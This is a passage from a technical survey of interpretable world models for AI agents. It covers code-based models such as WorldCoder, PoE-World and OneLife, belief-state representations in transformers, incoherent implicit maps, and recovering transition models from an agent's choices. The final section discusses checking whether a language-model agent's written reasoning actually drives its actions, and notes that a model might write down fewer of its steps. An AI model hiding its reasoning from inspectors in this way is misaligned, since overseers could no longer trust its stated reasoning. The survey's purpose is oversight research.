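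Once the outcome is fixed, nothing else is random, so every entry in the two tables is 0 or 1. Both variables take their values from the same outcome, so the cup can't end up in two places. The table for "the user has coffee" has 24 rows and the one for "the robot has coffee" has 12, but the rule gives the same information in three lines. The rule is only a shorter notation, so forecasts over many steps are as hard to compute from rules as from the network they describe.

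### An agent that writes and repairs its own model

Rules written in a general programming language can also use arithmetic, loops and objects. In *WorldCoder, a Model-Based LLM Agent* (Tang, Key and Ellis, 2024), the agent's model is a Python program with two parts. One takes a state and an action and returns the next state. The other returns the reward for a goal given in English, such as "open the door". A state is a list of objects with named fields, such as a door's position and whether it is locked. The method requires the world to be deterministic.

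The agent begins with at least ten random actions and records their results. GPT-4, a language model, receives a sample of these records and writes a program to reproduce them. The agent then runs the program on the whole record. If any prediction is wrong, GPT-4 gets the program back with some of the failures and tries to fix it. An ordinary planner uses the resulting program, without GPT-4, to predict the results of actions and choose which to take. If an action's real result differs from the program's prediction, another round of repairs begins.

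The program must also imply that the agent can reach its goal. If the goal is to open a door with a key the agent has never found, GPT-4 may write a reward for touching the key, which gives the agent a reason to go to it. As with factored Rmax, a reader could mistake this optimistic assumption for something the agent has observed.

In Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes onto targets, the agent built its model from its first 50 actions. Deep reinforcement learning needed more than a million steps to learn levels with two boxes. Writing the program cost about $15 in language-model calls, and the agent could then act without making more. GPT-4's training data almost certainly covered Sokoban, but this doesn't fully explain the result. A language model that chose moves directly solved only about 15% of basic levels, and the program-writing agent also learned a version with teleporters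 that stop working when a box blocks them.

Because the agent plans with the program, changing a line can change what the agent does. Tang and colleagues argue that people can audit such an agent's knowledge because programming languages are designed for people to read. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey, similarly describes the approach as moving the world model out of the language model into something that can be inspected and verified separately. However, the WorldCoder experiments measured solved tasks and costs, not whether a reader could find a mistake in the code.

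### Multiplying small programs

A single program becomes difficult to write correctly as its rules begin to interact. *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026) reports that a language model with 7 billion parameters failed to write whole programs with more than about eight interacting rules. Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *PoE-World*, instead combine hundreds of small programs, each of which predicts one attribute of one type of object. The name stands for "product of programmatic experts":

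p(o' | history) ∝ Π over i of p_i(o' | history)^θ_i,

where o' is the next observation, p_i is the prediction of program i, and θ_i is its weight. The symbol ∝ means that the results are rescaled to sum to one. The model treats the attributes of objects as independent given the history, so it can do this calculation separately for each attribute. It is therefore a factored model in which many programs share the work of each conditional probability table.

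The language model writes ordinary programs with definite results, such as one that sets the player's horizontal speed to −1 on a conveyor belt. The system turns each result into a probability distribution by putting most of the probability on that value and a little on the others. If a program doesn't set an attribute, the system gives all of that attribute's values the same probability, which cancels out when the probabilities are rescaled.

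Suppose program A sets the player's speed to 2 whenever someone presses "right", and program B sets it to −1 whenever the player touches a conveyor belt. Someone presses "right" while the player is on the belt, so the programs disagree. If only three speeds are possible and each program gives its own value a probability of 0.98, the combined predictions are:

| Speed | Program A | Program B | Combined, weights 1 and 1 | Combined, weights 1 and 0.5 |
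|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.4975 | 0.90 |
| −1 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.4975 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.01 |

In the last column, the score for a speed of 2 is 0.98 × 0.01^0.5 = 0.098. The scores for −1 and 1 are about 0.0099 and 0.001. Dividing each score by the total of the scores gives the probabilities.

If the two motions add up in the real game, the player moves at a speed of 1. The product gives this value almost no probability, because multiplying predictions doesn't add the effects they describe. The model would need a third program for walking against the belt. Lowering B's weight to settle the conflict would also weaken its prediction when the player stands still on the belt and only B applies. A weight of 0.5 reduces the probability of −1 in that case from 0.98 to about 0.83.

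The system fits all the weights together by maximum likelihood, choosing the values that make the recorded observations most probable. A penalty keeps the weights from growing too large. The system then deletes any program with a weight below 0.01, and it repeats the whole process when new observations arrive.

### Two Atari games

Piriyakulkij and colleagues tested the method on *Pong*, a table-tennis game, and *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which the player has to climb ladders and avoid a skull to reach a key. For each game, the system received a demonstration of fewer than 1,000 frames, which is under a minute of play, and then up to 3,000 steps of its own experience. The table compares it with WorldCoder, which had the same data and planner, and with PPO, a standard model-free method:

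| Method | Steps of experience | *Pong* | *Montezuma's Revenge* |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 100,000 | −21 | 0 |
| PPO | 20 million | 17 | 0 |
| WorldCoder | demonstration and up to 3,000 | −17 | 0 |
| PoE-World | demonstration and up to 3,000 | −12.3 | 100 |

A *Pong* score is the player's points minus the opponent's in a game to 21, so PoE-World still lost clearly. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, any positive score means the player reached the key. The score of 100 overstates how reliably PoE-World did this, because the planner had three tries with each learned model, and 5 of the 9 tries succeeded. The planner succeeded in 4 of 9 tries on a rearranged level with more ladders and enemies, without a new demonstration.

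PoE-World also learns constraints on what a scene can look like, such as that the player's feet line up with the top of a conveyor belt. Without these constraints, only 2 of 9 tries on the original level succeeded, although the model still predicted 30% of next observations completely correctly, compared with 31% with them. Models with similar one-step accuracy can therefore differ greatly in how useful they are for planning.

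### Laws learned in one life

*One Life to Learn* (Khan, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar product to Crafter, a survival game in which the player gathers materials, makes tools and fights creatures that move partly at random. Its system, OneLife, learns from a single episode without rewards. A language model explores the game, surviving for about 400 steps on average, compared with 100 for random play. For each recorded change, a language model then writes one or more "laws", each with a precondition and an effect.

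Each prediction uses only the laws whose preconditions hold, and only those laws have their weights adjusted when the prediction is compared with the result. The active laws therefore give a small set of dependencies for each state, as SPARTAN's switches do, but their preconditions are written in code that people can read.

The main test mixed the true next state with false ones that break the game's rules, making 7 to 11 candidates in all. OneLife did best, but it ranked the true state first in only 18.7% of cases. With the same laws, fitting the weights by PoE-World's method gave 10.8%, and leaving them unfitted gave 13.0%. Random guessing gave 8.5%, and WorldCoder, which assumes a deterministic world, scored 0%.

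It did better at comparing plans. In three scenarios, it correctly picked the better of two plans, some of them more than 30 steps long. For example, it predicted that making a sword before fighting zombies would do 2.03 damage per second, compared with 1.67 for attacking at once. The true figures were 2.0 and 1.0. However, people wrote both plans in every scenario, so the test doesn't show whether an agent could find good plans with this model.

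The combined prediction of two OneLife laws can be hard to guess from reading either one. For example, one law predicts that a skeleton stays where it is, and another predicts that each coordinate is equally likely to stay the same, rise by one or fall by one. If the first law gives no change a probability of 0.98 and has a weight of 0.24, the two together give each coordinate a 0.6 chance of staying the same and a 0.2 chance of moving in each direction.

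Consider a skeleton that stays still with probability 0.2 and otherwise moves one cell up, down, left or right with equal probability. OneLife's predictions would be exactly right for each coordinate separately. But because OneLife treats the coordinates as independent, it would give a probability of 0.16 to diagonal moves, which never happen, and 0.36 to staying still. The same mistake put the robot's coffee cup in two places, and rewriting the tables as programs doesn't remove it.

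### What a reader can check

A person can find problems by reading a single law. OneLife's law for making a stone pickaxe requires one piece of wood and one of stone but no crafting table, although the researchers' plans build a table before making a sword or a pickaxe. Someone who knows the game could spot this immediately. The tests might miss it, because the scenarios in which crafting fails lack materials, not a table. Adjusting the law's weight wouldn't fix it, because the weight is the same whether or not a table is nearby.

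Comments and names can also mislead readers, because the language model writes them but their wording doesn't affect how the program runs. The comment on the law that stops skeletons from moving limits it to skeletons that "aren't otherwise engaged", but the code applies to all skeletons. Some laws may not come from experience, because the instructions for OneLife's language model allow it to propose laws it hasn't observed, such as recipes similar to one it has seen. An inspector would want each law to list the observations that support it, just as each number in the taxi's tables needs a count.

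The combined effect of many programs is harder to check. For *Montezuma's Revenge*, PoE-World's model has more than 4,000 lines and WorldCoder's has fewer than 100. A person could read the shorter program in one sitting, but it wrongly predicts that the player can fly around the screen and includes a bullet-firing action that isn't in the game. The longer one captures how platforms and ladders limit the player's movement. Piriyakulkij and colleagues print example PoE-World programs of about ten lines each, which suggests that the full model has around 400 programs. WorldCoder's model of a simulated household has more than 250 lines. *One Life to Learn* gives no count of its laws.

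None of the experiments on these three systems measures how well people understand the programs. As with the course adviser, a useful test would be to plant an error in a program and see whether people notice it.

A program's weight is not a reliable measure of its importance. If two programs are identical, the model makes the same predictions whether their weights are 1 and 0 or 0.5 and 0.5, and the penalty on large weights is also the same if it depends on their sum. A program with a low weight may therefore be a good rule with several near-copies, and deleting it could change predictions more than its weight suggests.

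Software could make a prediction easier to follow by listing only the programs that affect it. In the conveyor-belt example, A favors a speed of 2 over −1 by odds of 98 to 1. B favors −1 by the same odds, but its weight of 0.5 reduces them to about 9.9 to 1. Dividing 98 by 9.9 gives combined odds of about 9.9 to 1 in favor of 2. A person can follow this calculation for two programs, and perhaps for ten, but it explains only one prediction in one state.

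### Objects, new situations and slow planning

All three systems receive objects with names and positions, not pixels. PoE-World gets them from a tool that reads the game's memory. Piriyakulkij and colleagues had to correct this tool by hand for each game, so they tested only two. Khan, Prasad and colleagues rebuilt Crafter so that its complete state was available as text. Vision systems that find objects in images could supply the objects instead, but any mistakes they made would carry over into the programs.

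Continuous motion is another difficulty. *VisualPatchWorld* (Bai, 2026) also represents the world's dynamics as code and reports an average planning success of 69.0%, 23.5 percentage points above the best earlier code-based method. Planning with the learned code worked nearly as well as planning with the true physics engine for navigation and for tasks that mostly involve grasping, but it did worse on tasks with a lot of contact and pushing. Checking the most promising plans in the true engine closed most of this gap, but a robot in the real world wouldn't have such an engine.

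A program can also reproduce all past observations and still fail in new situations. PoE-World correctly predicted 93% of the attributes of moving objects on the demonstration of *Montezuma's Revenge*, but 76% on frames from random play. It predicted 83% correctly on the rearranged level, which supports the claim that rules about types of object carry over to new layouts.

Tang and colleagues prove that, with a perfect planner, their agent needs at most D × (K + 1) actions to reach its goal. D is the number of steps between the two states that are furthest apart. K is the size of the largest set of observations where, for each observation, some program explains all the others but not that one. With D = 20 and K = 10, the limit is 220 actions. But a Python program can include a special exception for any single observation, so unless the programs are restricted, K is at least as large as the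 number of state-action pairs. The agent's fast learning therefore probably depends on the language model's tendency to write general rules, a tendency the theorem doesn't guarantee.

Testing on separate data is a more practical safeguard. *Mind-Studio* (2026) describes a system that runs its program on validation data, sends up to 20 mistakes to the language model for a local repair, and repeats this at most three times. After the first repair, though, the validation data have influenced the program, so an inspector would need fresh data to judge the final version.

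Planning with a program can take much longer than writing it. PoE-World needs about eight hours and $20 of language-model use to learn a model. Planning takes up to a day in most runs and may use around 100 processors at once. The first reward in *Montezuma's Revenge* is at least 100 actions away, and with eight possible actions at each step, there are 8^100 sequences of that length. So the planner first looks for a route between broader situations, such as touching a particular ladder or platform, then works out the individual movements. *Learning Abstractions for Hierarchical Planning in Program-Synthesis Agents* (2026) presents an agent that learns such broader descriptions itself, and reports that it needs less experience than WorldCoder.

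Training a neural network policy inside the program is another way to avoid slow planning. In one test by Piriyakulkij and colleagues, a network first trained in PoE-World's model needed 200,000 steps in the real game to beat random play, compared with a million for a network without that training. The network then acts without using the program, so, as with the StarCraft II player's graph, editing the program doesn't change the agent's behavior unless the network is retrained.

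## Language models and neural simulators: what transition model can be recovered

When a language model writes a world model as a program, people can read the program without knowing how the language model works. Many of today's strongest agents instead make their predictions inside a neural network, where it isn't clear what counts as the world model. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, notes that researchers have no agreed definition of the term. It distinguishes models built mainly to understand a situation from models built mainly to predict, and says that weaker interpretability can be acceptable in a predictive model if its simulations are accurate and controllable. Finding out what an agent with a neural world model expects its actions to do requires some method other than reading a program.

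### Predicting in numbers without names

DreamerV3, which Hafner and colleagues introduced in 2023 and which AXIOM later competed against, is a typical agent with a latent state. The state has two parts. The part called z consists of 32 variables with 32 possible values each, and an encoder computes it with the help of the current image. The part called h is a long list of numbers that summarizes what has happened so far. To imagine one step ahead, the agent computes a new h from the old h, the old z and the action. It then predicts the new z by

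P(z'|h') = Π over i of P(z_i'|h'),

and estimates the reward from both parts. This is the product form of a factored model, but every variable depends on the whole of h', which in turn depends on everything before it. A graph of these dependencies would have arrows between all the variables, and training doesn't name any of them.

A decoder can turn the imagined states into pictures, so a person can watch a forecast many steps long. As with the SmartVault, the pictures show only what a camera would record. The agent trains a policy on imagined sequences and then follows it without looking ahead, so changing how it predicts z' would change its behavior only after more training. The agent's successor, Dreamer 4 (2025), uses a transformer as its world model. It learned to collect diamonds in the game *Minecraft* from recordings of play, practising only inside that model.

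A language-model agent lacks even this much separation, because no separate part of its network takes a state and an action and returns the probabilities of the next state. A language model gives a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. An agent built on one writes a command, receives the result as more text, and writes the next command. We can ask the agent what a command will do, but its answer is also generated text, and the network may choose commands without computing such a prediction. To learn what transition model the agent uses, if any, we have to rely on its internal activity, its choices and its written reasoning.

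### Many models behind the same experience

An agent's experience doesn't determine which world model produced it. In *AI in a vat*, Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri (2025) study this problem for people who build simulated worlds to test AI agents. They represent everything an agent could experience as an interface, which gives the probability of each sequence of outcomes for each sequence of actions. Any hidden state and update rule that reproduce these probabilities make a valid world model, and no agent, however capable, could tell two such models apart.

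Rosas and colleagues give the example of a robot that holds a deck of 13 cards and sees only whether the top card is red or black. It can move that card to the back or shuffle the deck. A model of the deck itself has 13! states, or about 6.2 billion. They replace it with a model that counts the red and black cards seen since the last shuffle, which needs roughly 13² states. The counts are enough only until the robot has gone through the whole deck, because the colors then repeat in the same order. Even a model that remembers that order would need fewer than 17,000 states.

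One way to shrink a model is to merge states that lead to the same predictions. Among models whose state depends only on the past, the smallest is unique, and merging states in any other such model leads to it. A model can be smaller still if we stop requiring its hidden states to have ordinary probabilities. The probability of a sequence of outcomes y_0, …, y_t after actions a_0, …, a_t is

P(y_0, …, y_t | a_0, …, a_t) = u · A_t · … · A_0 · v.

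Usually, v lists the probabilities of the starting states, u is a row of ones, and each matrix A gives the probabilities of moving from one state to another while producing the observed outcome. A generalised transducer uses the same formula but allows negative entries, provided that every sequence of outcomes still has a valid probability.

To see whether this helps, we list what each hidden state predicts for every possible sequence of actions. If the row for one state is a weighted sum of other rows, a generalised model can do without that state. Suppose a robot faces two closed boxes. It can request a refill, which puts either a ball or nothing in each box at random and announces the contents. It can also open one box and see whether there is a ball, but opening either box empties both. There are four possible states:

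| Contents | Chance of a ball if the robot opens the left box | Chance of a ball if it opens the right box |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 0 |
| left only | 1 | 0 |
| right only | 0 | 1 |
| both | 1 | 1 |

No two rows are the same, so none can be merged. But the row for "both" equals "left only" plus "right only" minus "neither", so we can delete it. After the announcement that both boxes hold a ball, the robot's model gives a weight of 1 to "left only", 1 to "right only" and −1 to "neither". The weights sum to one, and the chance of a ball on the left is 1 × 1 + 1 × 0 − 1 × 0 = 1. The chance of a ball on the right is also 1. An ordinary model needs at least four states, because each of the four announcements makes a different pair of results certain and so needs its own state.

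The smaller model predicts perfectly, but it assigns a −100% chance to both boxes being empty, which makes no sense as a statement about boxes. The negative weight also prevents a simulation from drawing a hidden state at random and following it step by step, although the simulation can still calculate the probability of any result.

In general, Rosas and colleagues find the smaller model by singular value decomposition, a standard method for extracting the independent directions in a table of numbers. For the boxes, it would produce a constant and two other quantities. These could be shifted and rescaled versions of the chances of a ball being in the left box and in the right box, or they could equally be the sum and the difference of those chances. As with the lamp's brightness and warmth, nothing in the predictions favors the version that people would understand.

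### What this means for factored models

The paper describes a fundamental trade-off between efficiency and interpretability. However, it measures efficiency by the number of states, and a factored model does not need to list its states.

Suppose there are twenty boxes and opening any one still empties them all. An ordinary list has 2^20 states, just over a million, while the generalised model needs only 21 numbers. We could choose these to be a constant and the chance of a ball in each box, which a person can read. The model loses only the information about which balls occur together, and the robot can't check that anyway.

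Suppose instead that the robot can open the boxes one after another without emptying the rest. Each arrangement then produces its own pattern of results, so no row is a weighted sum of others, even with negative weights, and the model still needs a million states. Yet a factored model of this world needs only twenty yes/no variables, each of which depends only on its own previous value when the robot opens a box. The theorem therefore doesn't show that a compact factored model has to be opaque. It does show that a model can predict everything correctly with states that mean nothing to a person, so a network's accuracy is no evidence that its internal states correspond to situations we would recognize.

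Boyd, Nowak and colleagues (2025), in *From monoliths to modules*, work in the other direction and ask when a large model splits into small parts. In one example, an agent moves around a grid. Its horizontal position depends only on left and right moves, and its vertical position only on up and down moves. On a 5 × 5 grid, two parts with five states each can replace a single part with 25, and each can update its forecast using only the moves that affect it. To find such parts, they test whether a set of variables could be the output of a process running forward in time. If producing the variables would require information from the future, they can't form a separate part. One version of the test uses only observable signals. The method covers networks of parts without feedback loops, so it doesn't yet apply to two parts that keep influencing each other.

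### Belief states inside transformers

These results concern models that could exist. To find out what networks actually learn, researchers have trained small transformers on sequences from processes whose hidden states they knew. *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (Shai et al., 2024) used a process called Mess3, which has three hidden states and produces one of three symbols at each step. An ideal observer who sees only the symbols would keep a probability for each hidden state and update all three after every symbol. Together, the three probabilities are the observer's belief state. They sum to one, so each belief state is a point in a triangle, and the points for all possible sequences form a fractal.

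The transformer learned only to predict the next symbol. Its residual stream is the list of numbers it carries from layer to layer for each token. Projecting these numbers onto a plane with a linear formula produced almost the same fractal. The match was closer in networks that predicted better.

A follow-up paper, *Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026), ran five hidden processes side by side and merged their outputs into one token. Three processes had three possible outputs each and two had four, which gives 3³ × 4² = 432 different tokens. The network received only each token's number, with no sign that the token combined five outputs.

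Predicting each of the five processes from its past takes two dimensions, so a network that tracks them separately needs 10. Tracking them jointly would take 3^5 − 1 = 242. In a network with 120 numbers per token, accounting for 95% of the variation took about 100 dimensions before training and 11 by the end. A joint representation would have needed 135 for the same share. Networks with 480 numbers per token had plenty of room for a joint representation but gave similar results, so lack of space doesn't explain why the networks tracked the processes separately.

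To check whether the five processes occupied separate directions, the researchers varied the output of each process in turn while holding the other four fixed. The processes used a total of 14 dimensions when counted separately and 12 when taken together, so their directions overlapped only slightly.

Two of the five processes belong to the wider class whose hidden states need not have ordinary probabilities. The network represented these two as accurately as the other three. Trained networks can therefore use the kind of state that Rosas and colleagues call opaque. In this experiment, people could recognize that kind of state only because they had designed the process.

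The network also represented the processes in separate subspaces when they formed a chain in which each depended on those before it. This works as long as no dependence between the processes remains once the token is known. The subspaces identify the variables, much as Action-Controllable Factorization did for images, but they don't show which variables influence which. To learn that one process drives another, an inspector would have to measure how each subspace changes in response to the others.

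### When the parts are not quite independent

Shai and colleagues then replaced some tokens with random ones. This links the processes, because an observer can't tell whether a given token is genuine, and the doubt applies to all of them at once. Suppose there are only two yes/no facts, A and B, which are independent and initially equally likely to be true or false. A token reports both correctly 80% of the time and is otherwise one of the four possible tokens at random. After a token that reports "yes" for both, the probabilities are:

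| True facts | Correct probability | Product of separate beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| both | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| A only | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| B only | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| neither | 0.05 | 0.01 |

The probability of 0.9 for each fact is correct. But multiplying the separate probabilities gives only a fifth of the true probability that both reports are wrong, just as multiplying the separate forecasts for the ring of computers understated the risk of a total outage.

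At every noise level tested, the networks first reduced their activity to about ten dimensions, within a few hundred training steps. With 20% random tokens, they stayed close to that. With more noise, they later expanded into higher dimensions and recovered the lost information. Early in training, the networks therefore make roughly the approximation that Boyen and Koller made deliberately when they dropped the links between clusters. Finding separate subspaces in a network would not show that the parts of the world are independent, since the network might only be approximating them as independent.

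Hiding information has a similar effect. Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs in feedback*, trained transformers on sequences produced by simple simulated agents that respond to one another's actions. When the sequences included every agent's actions, the networks represented a separate belief about each agent. For five agents in a circle, each passing messages to the next, separate beliefs need at most 40 dimensions, while a joint belief can need up to 59,048. With three to five agents, the number of dimensions in the networks' activity was within one of the number predicted for separate beliefs.

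Another experiment removed the actions of one of two agents from the sequence. An observer then has to guess the missing actions, and each guess affects what it should believe about both agents. This made the representation larger and harder to separate into parts. The ideal belief grew from 8 dimensions to about 22, and the networks' representations grew from an average of 16 dimensions to 27, with an increase in all ten comparisons.

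Ehrlich and colleagues also ran a version of the edit test. They replaced the network's belief about one agent with the belief that a different history would have produced, and left the other agent's subspace unchanged. The edit closed about 98% of the gap between the network's original prediction and the one the new belief implied. In these cases the network used the belief, but the method did not work well for every process they tried.

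Both 2026 studies used small transformers and artificial sequences, and both needed the true beliefs as labels to find the subspaces. Nobody has these labels for a large language model. Ehrlich and colleagues also prove that any sequence with two parts can be described as two agents responding to each other, and a sequence may allow several such descriptions. Finding two subspaces therefore doesn't establish that the world contains two corresponding things. Because these networks only predict sequences, the results also don't show what an agent expects from its own actions.

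### Valid turns on an impossible map

A network's world model can also be incoherent in ways that ordinary tests of its predictions don't reveal. Vafa and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi trips in New York. Given a starting point, a destination and the turns so far, each transformer had to produce the next turn. Almost every turn was legal. But when the researchers reconstructed the street map implied by the routes, they found streets with impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist.

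Predicting legal turns is weak evidence that a network has a consistent map, because many places allow the same turns. On the small taxi grid, a network that always predicted north as a legal move would be right in 20 of 25 cells without tracking the taxi's position. Vafa and colleagues therefore compared whole routes. Two routes that end at the same intersection should allow the same continuations, and two that end at different intersections should differ in at least one. For instance, on an open part of the grid, going east then north leads to the same cell as going north then east, so a network that allows different continuations after these two routes has no consistent map.

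The fault matters when a trip departs from the usual pattern. With only occasional detours, the network completed about two thirds of trips correctly, down from nearly 100%. Networks trained on random routes had more accurate maps and handled detours better than those trained on the shortest routes. The small taxi had the same problem when it drove north only without a passenger, because efficient behavior leaves out the cases that would correct the model.

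In a 2025 follow-up, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on simulated planetary orbits. It predicted the planets' positions well. They then gave it a little extra training to predict the forces on the planets, which would be easy for a network that had already learned Newton's law of gravitation. Its predictions implied a nonsensical law of gravitation, which changed from one set of solar systems to another. The network had learned patterns that worked for predicting positions but didn't carry over to predicting forces.

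The taxi results differ from the belief-state results partly because the tasks differ. Mess3 has three hidden states, and every sequence uses all of them, whereas a city has thousands of intersections, and most routes use only a few. Ehrlich and colleagues cite the taxi study as a warning that a world model may be incoherent even when researchers can decode it from a network.

### Recovering a model from an agent's choices

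Under strong conditions, an agent's choices alone are enough to recover its transition model. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves this for any agent that is good enough at a wide range of goals, however it was built or trained. The proof uses goals for which the agent's best choice depends on how likely a transition is, so the agent's choices can be used to estimate that probability.

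Suppose again that the taxi's engine sometimes stalls, so that a move north succeeds with probability 0.8. We give the empty taxi a goal it can satisfy in two ways. It can first attempt a pickup and then succeed at most k times in ten tries at moving north from a given cell, or it can first attempt a drop-off and then succeed more than k times in ten such tries. There is nobody to pick up or drop off, so the first action only determines which result the taxi needs.

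| k | Chance of at most k successes | Chance of more than k successes |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| 7 | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| 8 | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| 9 | 0.89 | 0.11 |

A perfect agent bets on "more than k" up to k = 7 and switches at k = 8. Dividing 8 by the number of tries, 10, gives an estimate of 0.8. We need only the agent's first action for each k, so the taxi never has to make the ten tries.

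A less capable agent may switch in the wrong place. Let δ be the largest fraction of the best possible success probability that the agent can lose on any goal. With δ = 0.5, the taxi could still bet on "more than k" at k = 8, because that bet's 0.38 chance of success is more than half of the best possible 0.62. It could not do so at k = 9, so it would switch at 8 or 9, and the estimate would be 0.8 or 0.9.

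More tries make the estimate sharper. If the true probability is P and the goal involves m tries, the number of successes has a variance of m · P · (1 − P). An agent can switch far from the average only if the bet it takes still has a reasonable chance of paying off, and a standard inequality limits how likely such distant results are. This gives

error ≤ √[ P(1 − P) / (m(1 − δ)) ].

The theorem expresses the bound in terms of n, the number of stages in a goal (its depth). Each of the m tries counts as two stages and the opening action as one, so n = 2m + 1 and the bound becomes √[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]. For P = 0.8 and a perfect agent (δ = 0), the error is at most about 0.13 with ten tries, 0.04 with 100 and 0.013 with 1,000. With δ = 0.5 and 100 tries, the error is at most about 0.06.

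The proof assumes that the world has a finite number of states, that the agent can see which one it is in, that the transition probabilities don't change over time, and that the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent must also stay within the limit δ on every goal in the family, including bets that are not part of normal taxi navigation. An agent that is good only at goals one step ahead need not contain a recoverable model. The New York network is consistent with the theorem, because its failures after detours show that it isn't competent at enough goals.

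Competence at every goal is probably the hardest condition for language-model agents to meet. An agent that does well on average may fail on the goals that test a particular transition, and the bound then gives no guarantee for that transition. Language-model agents also rarely see the complete state of their world.

Where the conditions hold, the method produces a model in the terms people chose when they wrote the goals. It also meets part of the use check, because the probabilities come from what the agent does and not from a separate explanation. But the model is a full table, which for the coffee robot has 64 × 4 × 64 = 16,384 entries, and finding each switching point among 1,000 tries takes about ten questions. Someone who already knew the variables could save most of this work by asking about one variable at a time. To test for an arrow from "raining" to "wet", we could ask how often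 a dry robot without an umbrella will get wet when it moves, with and without rain, and compare the switching points. The result would be a factored model of the robot's expectations, even if the robot stored no such model.

### Reading the agent's stated reasoning

Many language-model agents write out their reasoning before they act, and this often includes predictions in plain words. An agent asked to free up disk space might write that deleting a folder will also remove the only backup, so it should copy the backup first. Written predictions like this are the easiest kind of transition model to read. The variables are named, the predictions can cover effects over many steps, and nobody has to know the true states in advance or find subspaces.

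As with the explanations of the StarCraft II player, the text may not drive the choice, but an inspector can test this by changing the prediction. For example, the inspector can edit the reasoning to say that another copy of the backup exists, and let the agent continue from there. If the agent now deletes the folder without copying anything, its choice depended on that sentence, whereas if it still makes the copy, something else led to the choice. Even a successful test can't show that the agent wrote down every effect it took into account, and a prediction about one folder is not a general model of what deleting does.

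How much the text reveals could also change between models, for example if a newer one wrote down fewer of its steps. An agent's bets on outcomes don't depend on what it writes, so they can be used to check the text. If the taxi agent writes that moving north almost always works but switches its bet at eight successes in ten, its choices imply a probability of about 80%, which is lower than "almost always" suggests.
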